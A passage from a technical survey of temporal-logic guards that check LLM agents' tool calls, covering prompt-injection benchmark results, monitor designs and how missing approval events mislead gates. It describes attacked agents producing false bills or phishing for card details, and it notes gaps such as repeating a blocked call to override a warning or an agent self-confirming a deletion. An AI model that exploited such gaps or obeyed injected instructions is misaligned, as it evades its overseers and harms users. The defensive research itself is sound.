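The loss is statistically significant with bare refusals (p = 0.007) but not with feedback, where it is smaller (p = 0.21). This doesn't show that feedback eliminates the loss, since success in retail fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with feedback, though it rose slightly in the other two domains. The extra rule that an agent may modify an order only once stopped 158 calls in retail and could be responsible for part of the loss, but the results don't isolate its effect.

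Results for single models are noisy. The largest model completed 71.2% of tasks with feedback and 75.9% with bare refusals. But in 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only with bare refusals, the guard with feedback never refused anything, so the different outcomes came from variation between conversations.

The researchers sorted 1,613 refusals by what the agent would have had to do to correct the problem. In 298 cases it needed an earlier step, such as authentication, and in 185 it needed the customer's approval, so about 30% of the refusals were for preconditions that the agent might still have met. After a refusal without feedback, agents met the missing requirement and then completed the action in 34 cases, or 5.5% of the refused actions. With feedback, this rose to 48 cases, or 9.1%.

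LeanGuard can also search for a small change to a refused call and prove that the policy permits the changed call. It found such a change for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by wrong argument values. The search keeps the history fixed, so it can correct a refund's payment method but can't supply a missing approval. The researchers ran it only on recorded refusals, and the agents never received the corrected calls.

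**Violations outside the rules.** A language model also judged the runs against the benchmark's written policies, including the parts the researchers had not turned into rules. It found violations in 9.7% of runs without the guard, 5.6% with bare refusals and 6.5% with feedback. LeanGuard had allowed every call in the guarded runs that the judge flagged. Some of these verdicts were wrong, and the judge did not have all the data LeanGuard used. Others concerned requirements without a rule, such as when an agent may transfer the customer to a human. In a few cases, the simulated confirmation screen had recorded consent incorrectly, so LeanGuard relied on a confirmation it should not have had.

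### Results under attack

DTap is a benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to control an agent through malicious instructions. In a direct attack the instructions reach the agent in its prompt, and in an indirect attack they are in the data it reads. The researchers tested the same five models in seven of DTap's domains:

| | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
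| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The guard also severely reduced success on legitimate tasks, because the setup was read-only. Agents could read certain records but not change anything, and nobody was available to confirm an action. Success on legitimate tasks fell to zero in travel, finance and legal work. In the medical domain, the guard blocked patient registration, which accounts for about half of all the legitimate tasks lost. Telecom was the exception, because its legitimate tasks rarely require changes. Agents there completed 75.3% of legitimate tasks with the guard and 75.1% without it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

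These results mostly measure permission checks. Outside the medical domain, LeanGuard stopped 24,461 calls during attacks. About 60% of them lacked authority or approval, and only about 10% broke a rule about earlier events. LeanGuard's DTap policy does require a recent, unused confirmation for sensitive changes, but when nobody can confirm anything, that rule blocks every such change. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well LeanGuard would separate attacks from legitimate work if customers could give approvals.

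With LeanGuard in place, 289 attacks still succeeded, and none of them involved a permitted call that changed data. In 158 of these runs, LeanGuard allowed no tool calls. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount, a manipulated diagnosis or a request for card details under a pretext. A guard that checks only tool calls cannot stop such messages, even if its rules can refer to past events.

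## Agent systems that state preconditions in other notations

Dogwood and LeanGuard have past-time operators, but other agent systems state preconditions in future-time logic, regular expressions or small languages of their own. AgentLTL, by Elkoussy and Perez, and MENTOR, by Anand and colleagues, build on LTL. TRAC, from *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026), also builds on LTL. It is a monitor designed for companies whose products rely on models they cannot inspect. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes permitted runs with regular expressions. Agent-C, by Kamath and colleagues, has its own language of ordering rules.

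### One rule in five notations

The table shows how an author could write "delete only after approval" in each system. These systems mostly record the agent's own tool calls, so "approve" is a call the agent makes to ask the supervisor, and it succeeds only if the supervisor agrees. In the Sapien row, "other" stands for a choice among all the remaining calls.

| System | "Delete only after approval" |
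|---|---|
| AgentLTL | ¬Called(delete) ∨ Before(approve, delete) |
| TRAC | (¬delete U approve) ∨ G ¬delete |
| MENTOR | ¬delete W approve, or G(delete → O approve) |
| Sapien | `(approve . (approve + delete)*) ∥ other*` |
| Agent-C | `before(delete(record=r), True, f:approve(record=r), True)` |

TRAC writes out "weak until" in full because its basic syntax has only "strong until". MENTOR has both "weak until" and "once" (O), but its grammar allows O only in front of a single proposition and has no "since", so rules with revocable approvals have to use the longer future-time version.

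AgentLTL also has weak until, but the obvious formula, ¬Called(delete) W Called(approve), does not express the rule that approval must come before deletion. Elkoussy and Perez define Called(approve) as true at every position of a trace if an approval occurs anywhere in it. In the trace "delete, approve", it is therefore true at position 0, so the trace satisfies the formula. A gate that blocks only permanent violations would let the deletion run, since a later approval could still make the formula true.

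The predicate Before avoids this by comparing the first occurrences of two calls. But Before(approve, delete) is false if either call never occurs, so on its own it would fail every run without a deletion. The first half of the formula in the table accepts those runs. A rule for revocable approval would probably need a custom predicate, which can use the current position.

In Agent-C, `before` takes the restricted call as its first argument and the required earlier call as its third. The other two arguments hold extra conditions, which can also refer to the current state of the shop's data. Kamath and colleagues' rule about order lookups requires that the agent has already identified the customer and that this customer owns the order. Agent-C translates such rules into first-order logic, where this one has the same form as "for every deletion there is an earlier approval".

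Two of the LTL-based systems can also express rules that LTL cannot, because they have counting functions. In MENTOR, the rule "never more refunds than approvals" can be written as the condition count(approve) > count(pay) on a refund, where neither count includes the pending call. In AgentLTL, a rule can require the nth approval to come before the nth payment, for every n up to the number of payments so far.

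### Regular expressions and temporal logic

Sapien's operators are sequence (a dot), choice (+), repetition (*) and shuffle (∥), which interleaves two sequences in any order. The gate permits a call if the run so far, with the new call added, is the beginning of some sequence that the expression describes.

The shortest attempt to write the shop's rule as a regular expression, `approve . delete`, permits only one approval followed by one deletion, so it would refuse a search at the start of the run. A temporal rule like the shop's restricts only the calls it mentions, but a regular expression restricts every call, so whoever writes one has to allow for irrelevant calls. Shuffling the expression with `other*` does this, although somebody must update the list of tools that `other` covers whenever the shop adds one.

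Tiffany and colleagues want the gate to refuse unlisted calls. They have in mind general-purpose assistants, for which sending money may be right or may be theft, depending on the task. Before the agent starts, a language model writes a policy for the user's request. The model receives only the request and the tools' documentation, so instructions hidden in an email can't influence it. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy can require the agent to list the transactions first, and then let it send money only to a sender on that list and only in an amount listed there. The expression stores the first call's result in a variable, and a short Python function compares the second call with it.

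A regular expression suits this purpose because it describes a whole workflow. Tiffany and colleagues also cite its compactness and wide use in runtime verification.

Combining rules is harder with regular expressions. Two temporal rules can simply be joined with "and", which Sapien's grammar lacks. Shuffle is not a substitute, because each event counts for only one side. Suppose the shop wants an approval to permit both deletions and refunds, and an author writes

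`(approve . (approve + delete)*) ∥ (approve . (approve + pay)*)`

In the run "approve, delete, pay", the approval belongs to the left side because the deletion must follow an approval there. The right side then has no approval, so the gate blocks the payment. The correct expression is `approve . (approve + delete + pay)*`, again shuffled with the other calls. It is short, but the author has to merge the two rules by hand.

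Regular expressions can also count modulo a number, which LTL cannot do. Suppose a "toggle" command switches the shop's maintenance mode between on and off, and the agent may finish only when the mode is off. If the mode is off at the start, the number of toggles must be even. The expression is `(toggle . toggle)* . finish`, interleaved with the other calls.

No pure-past formula expresses this rule. Consider a run that so far consists only of toggles. As their number grows, the value of every pure-past formula eventually stops changing:

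- An atomic proposition has the same value at every toggle.
- "Not", "and" and "or" give a constant result once their parts are constant.
- Y φ settles one step after φ.
- Once φ and ψ have settled, φ S ψ is true if ψ is true, and false if both are false. If only φ is true, φ S ψ keeps its previous value forever.

The value of a formula at a "finish" event depends only on that event and on the values at the preceding toggle. After enough toggles, another one doesn't change the decision, although under the rule it should reverse the decision. Future-time LTL can't express the rule either, because it has the same expressive power as past-time LTL on finite traces.

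In practice the gate could just query the system to check whether maintenance mode is on. Rules that need modular counting are probably rare for agents, and having to list irrelevant calls matters more often.

Every pure-past formula over atomic propositions corresponds to a finite automaton, so it has an equivalent regular expression, though the expression may be much longer than the formula.

### Duties and preconditions in one language

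Anand and colleagues use future-time LTL because it can state what an agent must still do as well as what it must have done already. The manuals they work from, such as a company's rules for booking travel, restrict the order of calls and also require some calls to happen. In MENTOR, "check the distance before booking" and "eventually make the booking" are both LTL formulas, and software can analyse them together.

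Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, make a similar case for future-time LTL on finite traces. They compare it with policies in Datalog, a database query language, which can require an earlier event but not a later one. In their system, ContrAgent, a duty such as G(process → F notify) is "active" while the agent can still send the notification. If the session ends without it, the verdict becomes "fail".

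The gate in a future-time system has to work out which calls still leave a way to satisfy the formula. MENTOR does most of this work in advance. It turns the formulas into a game on a finite graph, in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. At each point in the game, it marks two kinds of call:

- **Unsafe** calls break a requirement immediately or make a later violation unavoidable.
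- **Progressing** calls bring the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty.

The game can therefore reveal some dead ends that a past-time precondition would miss. MENTOR also prevents the agent from finishing while a duty is open, at least until the run reaches a preset number of calls. A past-time rule on "finish" can do the same, but whoever writes the rule must first convert the duty into a precondition.

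The advantage of past-time formulas is that each verdict follows from the record alone. TRAC illustrates the difference. It uses formula progression, so a violation leaves the formula permanently false. To detect later violations, Alamdari and colleagues made a version that restores the original formula after each one. This version also restores the formula after it has been satisfied, which causes an error with the shop's rule:

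| Event | Formula after the event | Verdict | Formula after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| approve | true | satisfied | ¬delete W approve |
| delete | false | violated | ¬delete W approve |

The monitor reports a violation even though the deletion had been approved. The problem disappears if "approved" is a lasting condition that is still true at the deletion, rather than a momentary event. The past-time rule delete → O approve needs no reset and gives the correct verdict on this run in both cases.

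### How the systems decide a call

AgentLTL checks each proposed call against the trace so far, and its response to a violation depends on the setting. Under "block-and-warn", the agent gets a warning, but if its next call is identical, AgentLTL treats the repetition as a deliberate override and runs the call. An agent could therefore delete a record without approval by making the same call twice in a row. The "soft-block" setting doesn't allow this override, and it ends the run after three violations of the same constraint.

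Agent-C intervenes earlier, while the model is still generating the call. It parses the unfinished text, uses a constraint solver to check whether the call would break a rule, and if so makes the model generate that part again. Kamath and colleagues chose this method because changing one argument can take fewer tokens than refusing a whole call and starting over. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers do not fully expose. For these providers' models, Agent-C samples complete calls until one complies or it reaches a retry limit.

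MENTOR can also intervene during generation. It gives zero probability to tokens that lead only to unsafe calls and raises the probability of tokens in progressing calls. If a model doesn't allow this, MENTOR refuses the completed call and returns the relevant sentence of the manual with a suggestion. In the shop example, it would suggest calling "approve" first. If the problem is one of the call's arguments, the solver looks for a permitted value.

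Sapien translates its expression into an automaton and tracks every state the run could be in, together with the stored variables. It blocks a call if none of those states permits it. For a request such as "complete the items on my to-do list", the policy starts with a gap that Sapien fills once the agent has fetched the list. Policies can also include yes/no questions for a language model, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document.

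TRAC's basic version only reports violations. Its intervening version samples possible continuations to estimate the risk of a violation in the next three steps. If the risk is too high, it can add a warning to the prompt, choose the best of five sampled outputs, or take the output from a more cautious model. None of these guarantees that the next action complies, so TRAC reduces violations but does not enforce preconditions.

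Alamdari and colleagues prefer progression to an automaton because each rule stays separate and readable. An operator can see which rule failed and add or remove rules during a run, and the warning to the model can include the remaining formula.

The verdicts also depend on how a system recognizes events. TRAC and MENTOR can use a language model to label text, for example to decide whether a reply contains an approval. In Alamdari and colleagues' tests, six models labelled individual propositions with 98–99% accuracy in a science game, but only 77–79% in a truck-delivery task.

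### What the experiments measured

Elkoussy and Perez tested AgentLTL on artificial procedures, such as "call tool A on each item, then send even results to tool B and odd ones to tool C". Each of seven models made 360 runs per setting. The compliance score is the weighted share of constraints that a run satisfies:

| Model | Compliance without gate | With block-and-warn | Correct answers without gate | With block-and-warn |
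|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 50.8% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 43.3% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 55.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 98.9% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 94.4% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 82.8% | 76.7% |

Blocking raised compliance for five models but lowered the share of correct answers for five, so the paper's claim that it helped most models on both measures is wrong. The average share of correct answers rose by two percentage points only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. Soft-block lowered the average from 65% to 52%.

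DeepSeek-V4-Pro had usually found the right answer without following the prescribed order, so blocking may have interrupted methods that worked. These constraints are also stricter than most business rules because the researchers derived them from a correct run of each task, including the exact number of calls.

Elkoussy and Perez also wanted to use one set of rules for scoring, gating and training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward based half on compliance with the rules, a quarter on the answer and a quarter on similarity to a correct run. On two kinds of procedure absent from the training data, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2%. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the rules from that of the other half of the reward.

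Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*. With Agent-C, compliance with the rules rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The design should produce perfect compliance, so the share of tasks that the agents completed while complying is more informative. It rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Tasks that an unguarded agent completes by breaking a rule do not count as completed in this measure, which may explain part of the gain.

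Anand and colleagues used a harder measure for MENTOR: the share of tasks in which all five attempts succeeded. These are results for two commercial models on four sets of about 50 tasks each:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
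| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

The standard errors are 5 to 8 points, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The tasks include no customer conversations, so the results don't cover approvals that a person gives in a chat.

Much of MENTOR's benefit may come from its advice. Anand and colleagues compared it with AgentSpec, a rule-based gate, and used the same translation procedure to write both systems' rules. With the small open model Gemma 4, success on the retail tasks was 16% without a gate, 19% with AgentSpec and 40% with MENTOR. In one travel task, AgentSpec correctly blocked a request for business class in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest economy class, and 5 runs ended without any booking.

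Tiffany and colleagues report that agents under Sapien completed only a few percent fewer tasks than unrestricted ones across four models. To test security, they assumed that an attacker controls the agent completely and checked whether each policy permits any sequence of calls that carries out the attack. This test is stricter than running attacks against a particular model, because those attacks might fail for reasons unrelated to the policy. The policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they ruled out 62–85%, about twice as many as a list of permitted tools did.

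The TRAC experiments compared formal monitoring with language models as judges. The judges received a complete log and the rules in plain English, while TRAC used a language model only to label events. In the truck, cooking and science tasks, TRAC with a small labelling model detected violations more accurately than the largest judge models. Giving the judges perfect labels did not reliably help, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events rather than with recognizing them. However, the judges were scored against TRAC's own verdicts with perfect labels, so a mistake in its formulas or reset procedure could have caused correct answers from the judges to be marked wrong. The judges included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old, and the strongest current models might do better.

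In a further test on artificial logs, models had to decide whether one event occurred sometime after another. Smaller models became less accurate once the events were about ten steps apart, and at longer distances they did little better than guessing. Frontier models handled this simple pattern with events up to 1,000 steps apart, but lost accuracy when the rule had many branches.

No known study compares these notations while holding the rules, models and tasks fixed. The AgentSpec comparison comes closest because it derived both sets of rules from the same manuals by the same procedure, but only MENTOR gave advice. Agent benchmarks are a poor way to compare notations. If two formulas state the same rule correctly and the gate returns the same messages for both, the choice of formula should not affect the agent's behavior.

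## What happens when the record lacks the earlier event

A gate evaluates its formula on the recorded trace, which can differ from what happened. Suppose the supervisor approves a deletion by phone and nobody enters the approval into the system. The trace is "search, delete", the same as if nobody had asked the supervisor. O approve is false in both cases, so the gate refuses both deletions, even though the supervisor approved the first. The formula matches the shop's rule and the monitor evaluates it correctly, but the trace lacks the approval that would make the formula true.

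### Missing events can also make a gate too lenient

| Rule | Event missing from the trace | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| delete → O approve | the approval | refuses a legitimate deletion |
| delete → (¬revoke S approve) | the revocation | permits a deletion after the supervisor withdrew approval |
| pay → Y(¬pay S approve) | the first payment | permits a second payment on one approval |
| send → ¬O read | the reading of a confidential file | permits an email that the rule forbids |

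If an event happened but wasn't recorded, the gate is too strict when the rule requires that event and too lenient when the rule requires its absence. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns of both mistakes in monitors that treat an incomplete stream of events as complete. LeanGuard's policy of refusing when data is missing doesn't help, because an unrecorded event leaves no empty field for the gate to detect.

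### "Unknown" as a third verdict

If messages can get lost, no monitor can always answer by a deadline, always answer yes or no, and never be wrong. Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, prove this for violations whose evidence comes from at least two machines. The same argument applies to the shop. In one run the supervisor approves but the message gets lost, and in another the supervisor never approves. The gate has the same data in both runs, so it gives the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. The remedy is to allow a third verdict, "unknown".

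To use that verdict, the gate has to detect that an event is missing. One way is for the approval system to number its events, so that a gate that has received events 6 and 8 but not 7 can detect the gap. A lost final event leaves no gap, so the approval system must also report its latest number at regular intervals. Neither measure detects the approval by phone, which never entered the system.

When a rule requires an approval, a gate should refuse the call on "unknown" as well as on "false". The agent has to ask for an approval after "false", but after "unknown" the gate can first query the approval system again. For a rule about revocations, "unknown" also changes the decision, because a gate with only "true" and "false" would have permitted the call.

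A record can also contain every event but not their order. Wang, Ayoub and colleagues study a recorder for medical devices that saves events in batches in *Runtime Verification of Traces under Recording Uncertainty*. They define a past-time logic in which a formula is true if it holds for every order that fits the recording, false if it fails for every such order, and unknown otherwise. If an approval and a revocation fall into the same batch, O approve is true but ¬revoke S approve is unknown.

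The distinction between "false" and "undecidable" matters even more in an audit, where "false" amounts to an accusation. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment, and a separate server records the approvals. For one email, the server's log is complete and contains no approval, so the email broke the rule, even though the agent's own log contains a confirmation from the chat window. For another, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so the verdict is "undecidable".

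A signed log can still be incomplete. In the same case, the agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four. Zhao also cites an experiment in which a cryptographic chain over an agent program's own log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the program exposed all 28.

When a log is incomplete, the algorithm in *Policy auditing over incomplete logs* (2011) checks as much of the policy as it can and returns the rest as a smaller policy, which an auditor can check when more records arrive.

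### Replaying recorded attacks

The five approval rules from Kekatos and colleagues, which set no limit on an approval's age, show how much missing approvals matter in practice. The team replayed recorded runs from existing benchmarks, mainly AgentDojo and STAC, through MonPoly. STAC is a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of harmless-looking calls leads to a harmful final one. The team also used R-Judge, a set of agent records that its makers labelled safe or unsafe.

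A program first classified each tool call by words in the tool's name. For example, "delete" or "purge" marked a destructive action, and "confirm" or "consent" marked an approval. No agent ran during the replay, so the study measures when the rules raise an alarm but not how an agent would react to a refusal.

| Recorded runs | Runs with an alarm | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
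| AgentDojo, harmless runs of GPT-4o | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, alarm at the harmful final call | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |
| R-Judge, unsafe records | 71 of 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, safe records | 44 of 270 | 16.3% |

The evaluation of the formulas is reliable because a formally verified version of MonPoly and an independent monitor, DejaVu, flagged the same number of STAC chains.

In STAC chain 0, the agent exports data with no approval on record, and MonPoly raises an alarm. It raises no alarm on chain 395, the run described earlier in which a confirmation precedes the deletion. Every STAC chain is an attack, so this counts as a miss. The "confirmation" was the agent's own call to a tool named confirm_for_deletion, and the rule does not check whether a person agreed. The paper attributes all 136 missed chains to final actions outside its five categories, but that can't be right for chain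 395, which ends in a deletion.

### Why the AgentDojo figures do not measure past-time logic

None of the 6,899 recorded GPT-4o runs in AgentDojo contains an approval. O approve (an approval has occurred) is therefore false at every step, so delete → O approve is equivalent to ¬delete on these runs. All five rules then only check actions against a list of risky ones, and a keyword filter would flag the same actions.

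On the banking tasks, the rules flag 97.4% of successful attacks but also 19 of 24 harmless runs, because those tasks involve moving money too. A gate with these rules would be unusable, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend them only for choosing which runs a person should review.

The approvals are missing because nobody had a chance to give them. Each AgentDojo run has a single user message, which states the task, and the agent then works alone. In many of the harmless runs, the user presumably authorized the flagged action by asking for it, but the record contains no event that counts as an approval under the rules. Treating the opening message as a general approval would be no better, because attacked runs also begin with a user's request, so the rules would never raise an alarm.

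STAC has more conversation but hardly any more approvals. To check whether approvals are simply hard to record, the researchers also examined τ-bench, whose policy tells the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing data:

| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with a recorded approval before the risky or data-changing call | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

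For STAC and τ-bench, the second row counts language in the user's messages that grants permission. About 89% of the τ-bench runs change data, so roughly 36% of all its runs either omit the confirmation or express it in words the search did not recognize. The count can't separate these two cases, which is the same problem as the shop's phone approvals. τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't show how many attacks the rules would catch if approvals were available.

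Misclassified events can also add approvals to the record that never happened. The first version of the keyword list included "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matched the end of "slack". Whenever an agent invited a user to Slack or removed one, the program recorded an approval, and the rules raised no alarms for the rest of the run. After the researchers corrected this and a related mistake with read-only tools, the share of successful AgentDojo attacks that triggered an alarm rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

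### Rules that compare a call with earlier data

AgentDojo's records contain the results of earlier lookups, so past-time rules can use those results. For example, an agent might read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money in both a legitimate banking run and an attacked one. The recipient's account appears among the past transactions in the legitimate run, but only in an email in the attacked run. The rule transfer(p) → O known_payee(p) therefore permits the first transfer and refuses the second, even though the sequence of tools is the same.

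Kekatos and colleagues tested this rule and a similar one that permits emails only to recipients from an earlier directory entry:

| Rule | Successful attacks with an alarm | Harmless runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any transfer without approval | 79.2% | 11 of 25 |
| Transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 6 of 25 |
| Any outgoing message or export without approval | 42.5% | 7 of 46 |
| Email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 5 of 46 |

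Both rules remove a larger share of the false alarms than of the correct ones. The samples of harmless runs are small, so the researchers pooled runs from many models. Among 700 harmless banking runs, the payee rule removed 75 alarms and added none. The paper's tiny p-value for this result means little, because the new rule can only remove alarms. Most detections remain, which is the more useful result. The remaining false alarms are easy to understand, since people sometimes have good reason to pay somebody new.

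Records that contain untrusted text can mislead rules of this kind.

### What a record should contain

Kekatos and colleagues propose that benchmarks record twelve fields for each event:

| Fields | Use in rules |
|---|---|
| timestamp | limits on an approval's age |
| actor, tool, action | who did what |
| object, recipient | tying an approval to one record or payee |
| source, trust_domain | where data came from and how far to trust it |
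| approval_id | matching a call to its approval |
| session_id | excluding approvals from other sessions |
| state_before, state_after | rules about changes in the data |

AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge lack timestamps, so the researchers could test time limits only on logs they wrote themselves. In one of these logs, MonPoly accepts an export made 12 hours after the user's consent and flags the same export when it is made 48 hours after consent.

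The researchers point out that the fields are no use if the user never gets a turn in which to approve anything. The list also lacks a sequence number for detecting lost events and a separate field to distinguish a requested call from a completed one, as Dogwood's event kinds do. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also proposes recording changes to the agent's memory, such as when its software condenses the conversation or restores an earlier state.

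*Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that approvals are often missing or poorly represented in agents' records. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, however, can export each permission decision, including whether it came from the user, a configuration setting or a hook (a script that runs automatically). A rule that requires a person's approval should count only the user's decisions. The export omits the tools' arguments by default, and it truncates long values even when an administrator includes them. The record might therefore show that a user approved an email but not contain the email's full text.

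### When each agent knows a different past

When several agents work at once, there may be no single trace on which to evaluate a rule. Each agent knows its own events and what it has learned from other agents' messages. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) handles this by redefining "earlier". An event belongs to an agent's past only if the agent could know of it, because the event is its own or a chain of messages leads from the event to the agent.

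Suppose one agent, the TestRunner, tests a software patch, and another, the Committer, decides whether to merge it:

| Step | TestRunner | Committer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the required tests pass; it sends a report | |
| 2 | | receives the report |
| 3 | a later test fails; it sends an update | |
| 4 | | decides whether to merge |
| 5 | | receives the update |

The Committer's condition for merging is

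@TestRunner(status ≠ failed S status = passed)

The operator @TestRunner evaluates the condition at the latest TestRunner event that the Committer could know of. At step 4, that event is the sending of the first report, so the condition is true and the Committer merges the patch. A second condition, @TestRunner.candidate = candidate, checks that the report is about the same patch.

In a combined log ordered by time, the condition would be false at step 4 because the failure came at step 3. But the Committer can't enforce a rule that depends on a message it hasn't received, so it merges a patch that has already failed a test, just as a gate permits a deletion when a revocation is missing from its record. If that is unacceptable, the agents need an extra message, such as a final report from the TestRunner that the Committer must wait for. A central gate's record also depends on messages, so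 the gate would help only if it received the failure before step 4.

To evaluate these conditions, every message carries a count of the events its sender knows of from each agent, together with the latest truth values of the relevant formulas. The receiver keeps whichever information is newer. If the Committer learns of the failure through a third agent and then receives the older report of success, the counts prevent the old report from replacing the new one. Bollig proves that each agent computes the correct truth value for its own past, and Lean has checked the proof.

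Rule writers have to be careful with negation. If no message from the TestRunner has arrived, any condition that begins with @TestRunner is false, so the Committer's condition blocks the merge. But ¬@TestRunner(status = failed) would be true and would let an untested patch through.

The logic also assumes that agents communicate only by messages. If one agent reads a file that another wrote, the counts do not reflect what the first agent learned unless the developers treat the file as a message. A prototype exists in ZipperGen, a framework for programming groups of agents, but Bollig has not yet evaluated it on realistic workflows.
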